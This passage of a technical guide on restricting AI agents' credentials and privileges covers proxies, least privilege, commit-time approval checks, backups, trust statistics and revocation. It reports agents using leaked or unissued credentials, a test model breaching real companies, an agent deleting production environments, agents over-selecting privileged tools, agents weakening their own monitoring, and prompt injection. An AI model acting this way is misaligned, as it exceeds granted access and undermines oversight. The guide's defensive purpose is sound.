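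A proxy can also let an attacker's program use an approval that the user gave for another program. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes this danger for a tool server that connects many agents to an outside service, such as a file store, under a single fixed identity. The user approves the connection once, and the file store records the approval. Later, an attacker registers their own program with the tool server and gets the user to follow a link. Because the request carries the tool server's identity, the file store skips its approval page, and the attacker's program gains access to the user's files.

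Consent failed here because the user agreed to let in one agent, but the file store recorded agreement to the whole tool server. MCP therefore requires such a server to keep its own record of which programs each user has approved. Before contacting the outside service for a new program, the server must show the user a page with the program's name, the access it wants and where the resulting credentials will go.

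Some proxies pass the agent's token straight on to the next service. MCP forbids this, so the proxy has to obtain a separate token for that service. Otherwise, the service may treat the agent's token as already checked, its logs may show the request as coming from the wrong party, and anyone holding the token can easily bypass the proxy's limits by sending it to the service directly.

A proxy also keeps many credentials in one place, so a flaw in it exposes all of them. This is usually still safer than keeping copies on many laptops, because one team can monitor and update a single system. But the machine running the proxy needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive account the proxy can access, and the agent must not be able to change the proxy's settings.

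### Credentials for the failing tests

In the earlier invented example, turning on the network gave the developer's agent access to 53 outside resources through three stored credentials. The same four choices reduce that to two:

| Original credential | Replacement | Outside resources |
|---|---|---|
| Code-host token for 40 repositories | A 15-minute token in the agent's own name, for one repository, held by a proxy | 1 |
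| Password for 12 databases | None, since a test database with made-up data runs in the agent's container | 0 |
| Registry token that may be able to publish | A read-only token, held by the proxy | 1 |

The proxy renews the code-host token if the task takes longer than 15 minutes, so the agent never handles a refresh token. The code host still needs a rule that blocks the agent from pushing to the main branch, because a token for one repository usually covers all its branches.

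A developer working alone who doesn't want to run a proxy can get most of the benefit by creating a separate token for one repository, with the shortest expiry the code host allows, and running the agent in a container that holds no other credentials. The agent could still leak that token, but a thief could use it only on that repository and only until it expired.

### Access by another route

These choices govern the credentials that someone issues to an agent. An agent may also obtain others.

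TechRadar reported a second case from NordLayer. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the company's official MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

The employee probably just wanted to get on with the job, and nothing suggests that they read anything they weren't allowed to see. The restriction failed because the company had put it on only one connection, while Confluence still accepted a personal token for the same pages. A restriction on what agents may read has to apply at the service, for instance by requiring an administrator's approval for new API tokens. NordLayer also advises giving employees an approved way to get what they need, which is sensible because someone with a legitimate task and no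 permitted route has a reason to look for another.

In the other case, an agent found and used credentials belonging to companies outside its test. In May 2026, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks, was testing Google's Gemini by having it attack simulated companies. The test environment was supposed to be offline but had an internet connection. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini got into three real companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, in two cases Gemini's web searches led it to public code repositories containing other companies' credentials, which it used. In the third, the simulated company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed a password.

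Google says that the model stopped each time it worked out that the company was real, and that it did no damage. The claim that it stopped relies on Google's account. Google made sure the three companies knew about the breaches but didn't announce them, and The Wall Street Journal made them public in September. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive actions in the real world. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three similar incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, because the model's task in these tests is to break into systems.

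The SC Media commentary argues that this was never really an AI story, because the companies had left working credentials in public and never revoked them. That is a fair criticism of the two companies, and they are the ones who should fix it, but the commentary leaves out the agent's behavior, which is the operator's concern. Gemini, the PocketOS agent and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face all treated a credential that happened to work as one they could use. An operator can't list every key that strangers have left in public code, so the practical way to keep an agent from finding or trying those keys is to restrict its network access to approved destinations.

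An organisation should also assume that other people's agents will find its exposed credentials. Deleting the file that contains a credential isn't enough, because Git history keeps old versions and others may already have copied the credential. It keeps working until someone revokes it.

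## Granting administrator rights over production systems

A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Engineers have good reasons to give an agent an administrator role over production systems, since faults can happen at any hour and the cause may lie in any of dozens of accounts. But the role also lets the agent delete a service while trying to repair it. This may have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025.

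### An outage with two explanations

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which cited four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the system ran on. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers involved also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

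Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

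These accounts are compatible, because Kiro may have chosen a drastic repair that a badly configured role then allowed. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

The two versions suggest different remedies. If the main problem was Kiro's choice, a more careful model or a check on destructive commands would help. If it was the role, AWS needed to narrow it, which would also protect against an engineer typing the wrong command. Narrowing the role is the better place to start because, in either version, Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment if its role hadn't allowed it.

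However, some people need permission to delete and rebuild production systems. For them, AWS introduced mandatory peer review of production access after the outage. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

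Another dispute followed in March 2026, after outages in Amazon's retail business. The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". That explanation also suggests that permissions and blast radius need fixing.

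Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the December outage. But whether an agent is more likely than a person to cause such an outage depends on how readily it uses the most powerful option available.

### How often agents take more privilege than they need

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues measured whether agents choose tools with more privileges than they need. They used ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios published in June 2026. Each scenario gives an agent one task and six tools, three with limited privileges and three with more than the task needs. Any one of the six can finish the task. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked this, so that an agent would have no good reason to choose a more powerful tool.

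The simulation also makes the limited tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. An agent has five turns and can retry the failed tool, try another limited one or switch to a powerful one. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

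This pattern is worrying in production because people often call in an agent when something is already failing. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. In real systems, though, an error may mean a tool is truly broken, so switching tools is often sensible. The benchmark shows that agents switch too readily when a retry or another limited tool would work, but it doesn't measure how often they cause damage.

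General safety training didn't solve the problem of over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small model's harmfulness score from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another model, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on all 544 scenarios. Each tool's description had an added label showing how powerful the tool was, with its type of access and a "cost" from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the task was to record an employee's new manager. The ordinary personnel tools had a cost of 3 or 4, while a tool that used master credentials to update every company directory had a cost of 9.

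The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. That largest reduction was for Qwen3.5-397B, whose results show what the agent did instead:

| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
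| Labels and the instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model usually tried all three limited tools once and then switched to a powerful one. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count this switch as over-privileged, although every limited tool would have worked on a second try. The instruction prevented more of these switches, probably because it told the agent to retry tools at the same privilege level first.

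The researchers also added irrelevant labels that gave each tool's response time. These labels didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9% of scenarios without extra information. It usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is often the right behaviour on a production system, even though the benchmark counts the task as unfinished.

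The exact rates are uncertain because Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but 12.9% in the follow-up. Newer versions have also replaced several of the tested models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic reported a case from real work in which Claude chose an administrator role when the user wanted read-only access to billing. The role gave full control over the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the action. Anthropic selected this case to show its classifier working, so it isn't evidence of how often agents make this choice.

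The mistake could have outlasted the task, because a role stays in place until someone removes it. A company can avoid depending on the classifier by limiting which roles the agent may grant. An agent that sets up billing access needs permission to grant the billing role and no others.

### Separating the right to propose from the right to apply

An agent can do much of an administrator's work without permission to change production. It can investigate with a read-only role and propose changes. After a reviewer approves a change, a separate deployment system applies it using a role that the agent never holds. If the agent decides to delete an environment, it can only propose the deletion, which the reviewer can reject.

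Kiro's own developers now work in roughly this way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro, with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence in less than 14 minutes. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do next. The agent has also begun drafting repairs, but a person has to review each one.

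This agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, so withholding the right to change production affects a small part of its work. Somarouthu works on the product, and a successful investigation doesn't show how often the agent reaches the wrong diagnosis. Still, if the agent can't change production, a wrong diagnosis wastes the team's time, whereas an agent with an administrator's role might act on it.

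This separation can fail in several ways:

- The agent can approve its own proposal, or edit the settings of the deployment system that applies it.
- The reviewer doesn't read the proposal. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48% always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. The company behind the survey sells code-scanning software.
- The reviewer reads the agent's summary, which leaves out the deletion. The deployment system should produce its own list of what it will create, change and delete.
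- Production logs contain passwords or customer records. A read-only role then protects the systems but exposes the data.

An operator can test the separation by using the agent's credentials to attempt a harmless change in production, such as editing a label on an unused server. The attempt should fail.

### Roles that expire and privileges that cost something

When a task requires administrator rights, temporary elevation limits how long they last. The person or program requests a role for a stated job, an approver or a fixed policy determines whether to grant it, and the system removes the role after a set time. As with a short-lived credential, the time limit offers little protection while the role is active, so the role still has to exclude actions the job doesn't need.

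*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), by three of the researchers who tested the privilege labels, proposes a more elaborate system. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others from a range that its owner has approved. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. Some combinations are forbidden however much of the budget is left, including the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two together.

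Each borrowed permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The basic cost per minute is:

cost = multiplier × total weight of the borrowed permissions

The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of the Rule of Two's three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would give the session all three. Repeated requests also raise the cost.

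Suppose a coding agent has one property because it has already read bug reports from strangers. Borrowing permission to read a public repository's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also borrows permission to write there, it gains a second property, and the two permissions together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

In the researchers' example, an agent that requests both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. A more careful agent reads the code first, requests write access only when it has a fix, and returns both permissions when it finishes. It uses 93 units, including a small addition for a repeated request, and holds write access for six minutes.

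The paper also works through an attack in which planted text tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it from borrowing more. The system blocks it from publishing anything, even after the read access expires, because the private code is still in the agent's context.

This proposal uses an invented example, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. The separate test of privilege labels covers only whether agents respond to seeing how much privilege a tool uses when nothing enforces a limit. The labels helped, but often they only delayed the use of a powerful tool. The enforced budget and the forbidden combinations are more promising because they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. However, they work only if every route to the system goes through the service that grants permissions.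 A leftover token that works without that service would bypass the whole scheme.

The budget also limits how long an agent holds access but not how much harm it can do in that time. The maximum time falls as the permission's weight rises, from 60 minutes for reading to 20 for writing. By the same formula, administrator permission would last less than seven minutes, which is still ample time to delete a production system. The researchers recommend forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval each time.

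### Checking authority when a change becomes permanent

An approval can become out of date before anyone uses it. Suppose a manager approves a software release at noon and the agent reads the approval. The manager withdraws it at 12:05, but the agent still publishes the release at 12:10. A check that compares only the files will pass because the software hasn't changed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation as a remedy. The service that makes a change permanent has to check the agent's authority as part of the same operation, leaving no gap in which an approval could lapse. It checks that:

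- the approval is still in force and covers this exact change
- the facts behind the approval are still true, such as the contents of a script
- any steps that had to happen first have finished
- the request has the same target, operation and content as the approved one
- nobody has cancelled the workflow that produced the request.

All the evidence that a change is approved has to come from the same approval. For example, a manager might approve a change to version 7 of a record. The record then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. A check that tests status and version number separately could combine the first approval's active status with the second's correct version number, and accept a change that no current approval covers.

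Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval failed to cover what the product did. In 12 cases, the product ran something different from what the user had approved, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something changed between the approval and the run. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents. The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws.

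One experiment had agents fix software bugs, test the fixes and publish them. After an agent read its approval, the researcher withdrew its permission to publish to production without telling it. Without the extra check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. With the check, none of their 12 attempts reached production. In 11 of those runs, the agent published to a staging system instead, which its instructions allowed.

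The agents mostly respected a withdrawn approval if someone told them about it. In a separate set of 36 runs, Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 unauthorised changes when it got no notice of the withdrawal and none when it did. With a tool for looking up the current status, it still completed 22, often because it didn't use the tool. It's safer to have the service check the approval than to rely on the agent to do so.

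The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. It is harder to write the policy and make sure that no change can bypass the check. The check enforces only the rules someone has set, so if AWS required no second approval in December and Kiro's role allowed the deletion, a commit-time check would have allowed it too.

### Deletion delays and backups the agent can't reach

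The safeguards so far try to stop bad changes, but some will get through, so the company needs a way to recover. With a deletion delay, the service hides or switches off a resource and erases it only after a waiting period, which gives people time to notice a mistake. The delay has to cover every route to deletion, which Railway's didn't at the time of the PocketOS incident. The agent's role also mustn't include permission to shorten or skip the waiting period.

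Even if permanent deletion is delayed, customers lose access as soon as an agent deletes a live environment, although restoring it should be quicker than rebuilding it from nothing. A delay on deleting a whole database also doesn't protect the individual records inside it.

Independent backups cover these cases. They should be in a separate account, and neither the agent nor the production administrator's role should have permission to change or delete them. The backup system can read from production and make its own copies, so production never needs a credential for the backup account.

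The company needs copies of the database from several earlier times, because a live copy may repeat a deletion within seconds. These copies should go back further than the time it might take to notice a subtle error. A failure can erase everything added since the last backup, which could be almost six hours of records if backups run every six hours. The company should also back up the settings needed to rebuild the servers, since data alone won't restore a deleted environment.

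Two tests show whether the arrangement works. In the first, an operator tries to delete a dummy backup, using the agent's role and then the production administrator's. Both attempts should fail. In the second, someone restores a real backup into an empty environment and times it. Without this test, the company doesn't know whether the backup is usable or how long customers would have to wait.

### One database change from request to rollback

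In a hypothetical example, an online shop's production database is running out of disk space, and an engineer asks an agent to move it to larger storage. The agent can read production systems and propose edits to the text files that hold the company's server settings. A separate deployment system applies the edits once someone approves them.

1. **Request, 10:00.** The agent checks how fast the disk is filling and estimates that nine days remain. One query fails with a temporary error. The agent could request emergency administrator access, but that tool has a high privilege label and its instructions tell it to retry first. The second query works.
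2. **First proposal, 10:20.** The agent edits the storage setting. The deployment system calculates what the edit would do and reports that it would delete the database and create an empty one, because this type of storage can't grow.
3. **Review, 10:40.** The database's owner sees the deletion and rejects the proposal. The agent then suggests creating a larger database beside the old one, copying the data and switching the shop over. Deleting the old database will need a separate proposal.
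4. **Approval, 11:30.** The owner approves the new plan. The approval identifies the exact plan and the current version of the production settings, version 7.
5. **Check before the change, 14:00.** A colleague has changed the database's memory settings since the approval, so production is now at version 8. The deployment system refuses to proceed. The agent updates the plan, and the owner reviews and approves it again.
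6. **Temporary role, 14:30.** The deployment system receives a role for 45 minutes. It can create a database, copy data and change which database the shop uses. It can't delete databases, alter backups or grant roles.
7. **Switch, 15:00.** The deployment system briefly pauses new orders while it copies the last records, then connects the shop to the new database.
8. **Rollback, 15:20.** Some payments start to fail, so the engineer on call reconnects the shop to the old database. The temporary role expired five minutes earlier, so the engineer needs a separate permission for this. Orders placed since 15:00 exist only in the new database, and someone has to copy them back.
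9. **Deletion, two weeks later.** The team has fixed the payment problem and switched successfully. The agent proposes deleting the old database and the owner approves. The service keeps it for another seven days in case something still depends on it.

If the owner had missed the deletion in the first proposal, the temporary role would still have blocked it. If someone had carelessly given that role permission to delete, the delay would have kept the old database recoverable. If the delay had also failed, the company could have restored a backup but would have lost any orders placed since it was made.

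With these steps, a change that might take an hour took most of a day, which is reasonable when the disk has nine days left. During an outage at night, the company may accept a quicker review by whichever colleague is on call. It has much less reason to relax the limits on the role, the deletion delay or the protection of the backups, because these add almost no time to an urgent repair.

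## Deciding when to widen access and when to withdraw it

If an agent proposes good database changes for long enough, someone will suggest letting it apply the routine ones itself. Suppose it has taken 3,000 actions over 15 days without a failure. A short calculation shows how much that record proves, provided the agent's next job resembles its last one.

### The rule of three

Assume that every action has the same chance of failing, p, and that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Each action then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only one time in 20:

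(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n. Doctors also use it, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because no patient has yet been harmed.

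After 3,000 actions without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 200 actions a day, that rate would mean one failure every five days on average. The agent may fail far less often, but 3,000 clean actions are too few to show that.

Five days is a third of the 15-day trial, and the ratio stays the same however long the trial lasts:

| Clean trial | Actions at 200 a day | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures could still come |
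|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 3,000 | 0.1% | Every 5 days |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 0.05% | Every 10 days |
| 150 days | 30,000 | 0.01% | Every 50 days |
| 30 years | 2.2 million | 0.00014% | Every 10 years |

A team that accepts losing an hour of work every five days might still not accept losing its production database every ten years. Ruling that out would take a 30-year trial, which is impractical. For failures that serious, the decision has to rest on the limits and backups that would contain the damage.

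The bound also ignores earlier evidence, so it is not a best guess. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate, but doctors already knew that the old dye's rate was 0.15%. Winkler and colleagues included that knowledge and calculated an upper bound of 0.11%. The owner of an agent may have similar information, such as another team's experience with the same model on the same work.

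With no such information, an owner could start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 3,000 clean actions, the expected rate is then about one in 3,000, or one failure every 15 days. But this starting point assumes a 50% chance that the agent fails at more than half of its actions, which Winkler and colleagues would call unrealistic. The owner can use the expected rate to plan for ordinary losses and the upper bound to judge whether the team could cope if the agent fails more often than expected.

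### What the count leaves out

The calculation assumes that failures happen at random, but attackers can wait until an agent has access worth stealing and then try repeatedly. A record with no attacks therefore doesn't help predict what they will do.

Adversarial tests fill part of this gap, and the rule of three applies to them too. In the Trajectory Labs test of auto mode, all 720 injection attempts failed, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.42% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. But the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent trials and the bound rises to about 4%.

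An agent with new permissions takes on new tasks, so most of its old record may be irrelevant. Suppose that only 12 of the 3,000 actions changed a database. The upper bound on the failure rate for database changes is then about 22% (the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n when n is this small). The other 2,988 actions, mostly reading files and running tests, are weak evidence of how the agent will use write access.

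OpenAI had a much longer record. In March 2026, according to SecurityBrief, it said it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months without one alert at the highest severity level. The Hugging Face break-in came four months later, during cyberattack tests, so the earlier record may have been accurate about coding but no help in predicting the break-in.

A model update can improve one kind of agent behaviour while making another worse. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol but acted more responsibly in web browsing and workplace tasks. OpenAI then cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

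An operator can't restart a six-week trial every time a vendor releases a small update. A workable compromise is to fix the model version where the product allows it, run a short standard set of tests after each harness change, and repeat the full adversarial tests for each new model. Until a new model passes, it should have only the access the team would give an agent with no track record.

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies warn in joint guidance that agents may also behave differently when they are being tested. The agencies recommend varying the conditions of an evaluation, including its timing and whether other agents are present. A team can also compare test results with the agent's behaviour on ordinary work, and a large difference is a reason to distrust both.

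The count is accurate only if the team notices failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The assistant in the NordLayer case sent passwords to an outside service in ten sessions, and a team that checked only its code reviews would have counted all ten as successes. Failures also differ in severity, so a team should count minor ones, such as a misnamed file, separately from serious ones, such as a deleted customer database.

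### Does 90% approval justify autonomy?

Some teams first have the agent propose actions, then let it act on its own once people approve most of its proposals. *The Read-Only Ratchet*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, suggests that an approval rate above 90% is evidence that the agent understands the boundaries of its task.

If an agent makes 200 proposals a day and people approve 90% of them, they reject 20. Without the approval step, the agent would carry out those 20 as well. Many would be harmless, but if only one in 100 rejected proposals were dangerous, the agent would take a dangerous action every five days on average.

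The approvals aren't reliable evidence either, because a high approval rate can reflect the reviewers' habits more than the agent's judgement. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 95% of dangerous commands late in a session. With reviewers that tired, an agent that proposed only dangerous commands could have passed the 90% test.

The rejected proposals are more informative than the percentage. Someone should sort them by what would have happened if the agent had carried them out. If three of 300 rejected proposals would have deleted live data, the agent isn't ready to make changes alone, even if the other 297 were rejected over style.

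For later stages, the blog post requires more than approval: the agent must go 30 days with no anomalies and no attempts to go beyond the task, and it returns to the previous stage if either condition fails. This is a better test than approval alone because it checks for harmful behaviour and can be reversed. However, 30 days without a failure is still consistent with an average of one failure every ten days. An agent that acts only twice a day would finish with 60 actions and an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate per action.

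### A gate between stages

After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. To follow that advice, a team needs to decide in advance what would make it confident.

Suppose a team wants to let its agent apply changes to a staging database, which holds made-up data. The gate could have six requirements:

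1. **A stated need.** The person asking for access describes the work that the agent can't do now and explains why a smaller grant wouldn't be enough. Here, an engineer has to apply about ten of the agent's changes each week. "Making the agent more autonomous" isn't a need.
2. **The blast radius of the new grant.** The team works out what the grant adds, with and without the controls. In this case the worst outcome is a broken staging database, which takes 20 minutes to restore. If the count reveals a route to production, someone has to close it first.
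3. **Adversarial tests at that level.** The agent gets the new permission in a disposable copy of the system, and testers try to make it misuse that permission. They plant instructions in bug reports, give two databases similar names, make the limited tool fail and leave a dummy administrator credential within reach. Tests from an earlier stage don't count, because the agent couldn't misuse a permission it didn't have.
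4. **A trial period.** The agent uses the permission on real work while someone checks every change. The team sets a minimum number of changes as well as a number of weeks.
5. **An expiry date.** The permission ends after, say, 90 days unless someone shows that the need still exists.
6. **A named owner.** One person approves the grant, receives the alerts and answers for what the agent does with it.

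The team should set the pass marks before the tests begin, when nobody is yet tempted to excuse a bad result.

If the trial lasts six weeks and all 60 changes succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%, or up to one bad change every two weeks. That is acceptable for a database the team can restore in 20 minutes. It is far too high for production, where the agent should keep proposing changes for the deployment system to apply.

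A trial can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model it had designed to work alone for long periods, and monitored its use. According to a company statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what had happened, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. A team can do the same on a smaller scale by adding a test for each unexpected problem before the next trial.

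### Access that nobody takes back

The last two requirements of the gate, an expiry date and an owner, are easy to neglect because the agent works just as well without them. In a 2026 survey by the password manager company 1Password, 40% of developers said they gave agents persistent access to systems or credentials, which stayed in place after the task ended (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). The survey covered 1,000 full-time employees at US companies with at least 250 staff, half of them developers and half in IT or security.

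1Password sells tools for controlling this kind of access. One day after publishing the survey, it launched a product that creates temporary accounts and deletes them after each task (Mitchell, 2026, *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*). The 40% figure is still useful because developers were describing their own habits. The headline result that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations is weaker, because 71% of respondents reported gaps in their knowledge of which agents were using credentials, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents access.

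Respondents also disagreed about who answers for an agent's actions at their company. Team or department leaders were the most common answer (24%), followed by the person using the agent (19%), while 5% named the agent itself. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller of 1Password said that responsibility should rest with whoever authorised the access. That is a sensible rule for approving access, because the person who grants a permission can refuse or narrow it, while the user who types the request often can't.

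An expiry date can itself cause problems. One network administrator in the survey described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired and nobody knew the agent depended on it. The owner should therefore get a warning a week or two before the date, along with a list of the jobs that use the permission. The access should still end if no one replies.

### What should trigger a withdrawal

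An operator can reduce an agent's access without first knowing why it took an unapproved action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

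A team can agree on the triggers in advance:

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The agent uses, or tries to use, a credential that nobody gave it | Stop the agent and revoke its access |
| It tries to change its own permissions, logs or monitoring | Stop the agent and revoke its access |
| A dummy secret turns up in a transcript or outside the system | Stop the agent and look for real secrets that left the same way |
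| It makes an unapproved change that it can't reverse | Remove write access and return to proposals |
| Blocked or rejected actions rise sharply | Require approval for every change until the owner has found out why |
| The vendor replaces the model | Return to trial limits until the tests pass |
| The owner leaves, or the expiry date passes | End the access |

The six agencies recommend restricting permissions automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly. This will sometimes interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong, so less serious triggers should reduce its access without stopping it. An agent that can still read and propose remains useful while someone investigates. Anyone on call should be able to withdraw access, but only the owner should be able to restore it, and only after the agent has passed the gate again.

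With one failure in n actions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n. An agent with one failure in 3,000 actions has an upper bound of about 0.16%, and needs roughly 1,700 more actions without a failure to bring that down to 0.1%. Waiting for more clean actions is enough only if the team can tolerate that kind of failure. If the agent deleted a customer's records, the team should change the controls that let it happen.

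### Logs the agent can't alter

Most of these triggers depend on a record of what the agent did. For each task, the log should contain:

- the original request, and who made it
- the agent's identity, with the versions of the model and harness
- every tool call with its exact inputs, and what it changed
- each approval or refusal, and the person or classifier that gave it
- which credential the agent used, identified by a label and never by the secret itself
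- every change to the agent's permissions
- the outside addresses it contacted

An agent with permission to edit this record could remove the evidence of a mistake without any harmful intent. In a hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened parts of their monitoring system during routine coding work.

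The agencies advise running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete a log before it goes through. The harness or credential proxy can send each log entry to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones. The agent's role shouldn't have permission to turn off this forwarding or shorten how long the account keeps the entries.

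The services the agent uses should keep their own logs too. If the database recorded a deletion that doesn't appear in the harness's log, the agent has a way to reach the database that the team doesn't know about. Comparing the two logs regularly is an easy way to find leftover tokens like the one at PocketOS.

### Revoking access in the right order

When a serious trigger fires, the team should stop the agent's sessions first, then revoke its tokens, and then replace the stored secrets.

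1. **Sessions.** Stop the running agent, any subagents and any jobs it has scheduled, using controls outside the agent. If the team revokes a token first, the agent sees a login error in the middle of its task. In both Anthropic's incident log and the PocketOS case, an agent with a credential problem went looking for another credential.
2. **Tokens.** Revoke the refresh tokens first and then the access tokens. Some services check a token without contacting the server that issued it, so a revoked access token may keep working until it expires. If it lasts 15 minutes, the team can wait. If it lasts a month, someone has to block it at the service.
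3. **Stored secrets.** Replace every password and key that the agent could read, including those it had no reason to use. This takes longest because other programs may depend on the same secrets and need the new ones before the old ones stop working.

The exception to this order is when an outsider is already using a secret. The team should then cancel that secret immediately, even though some programs will break.

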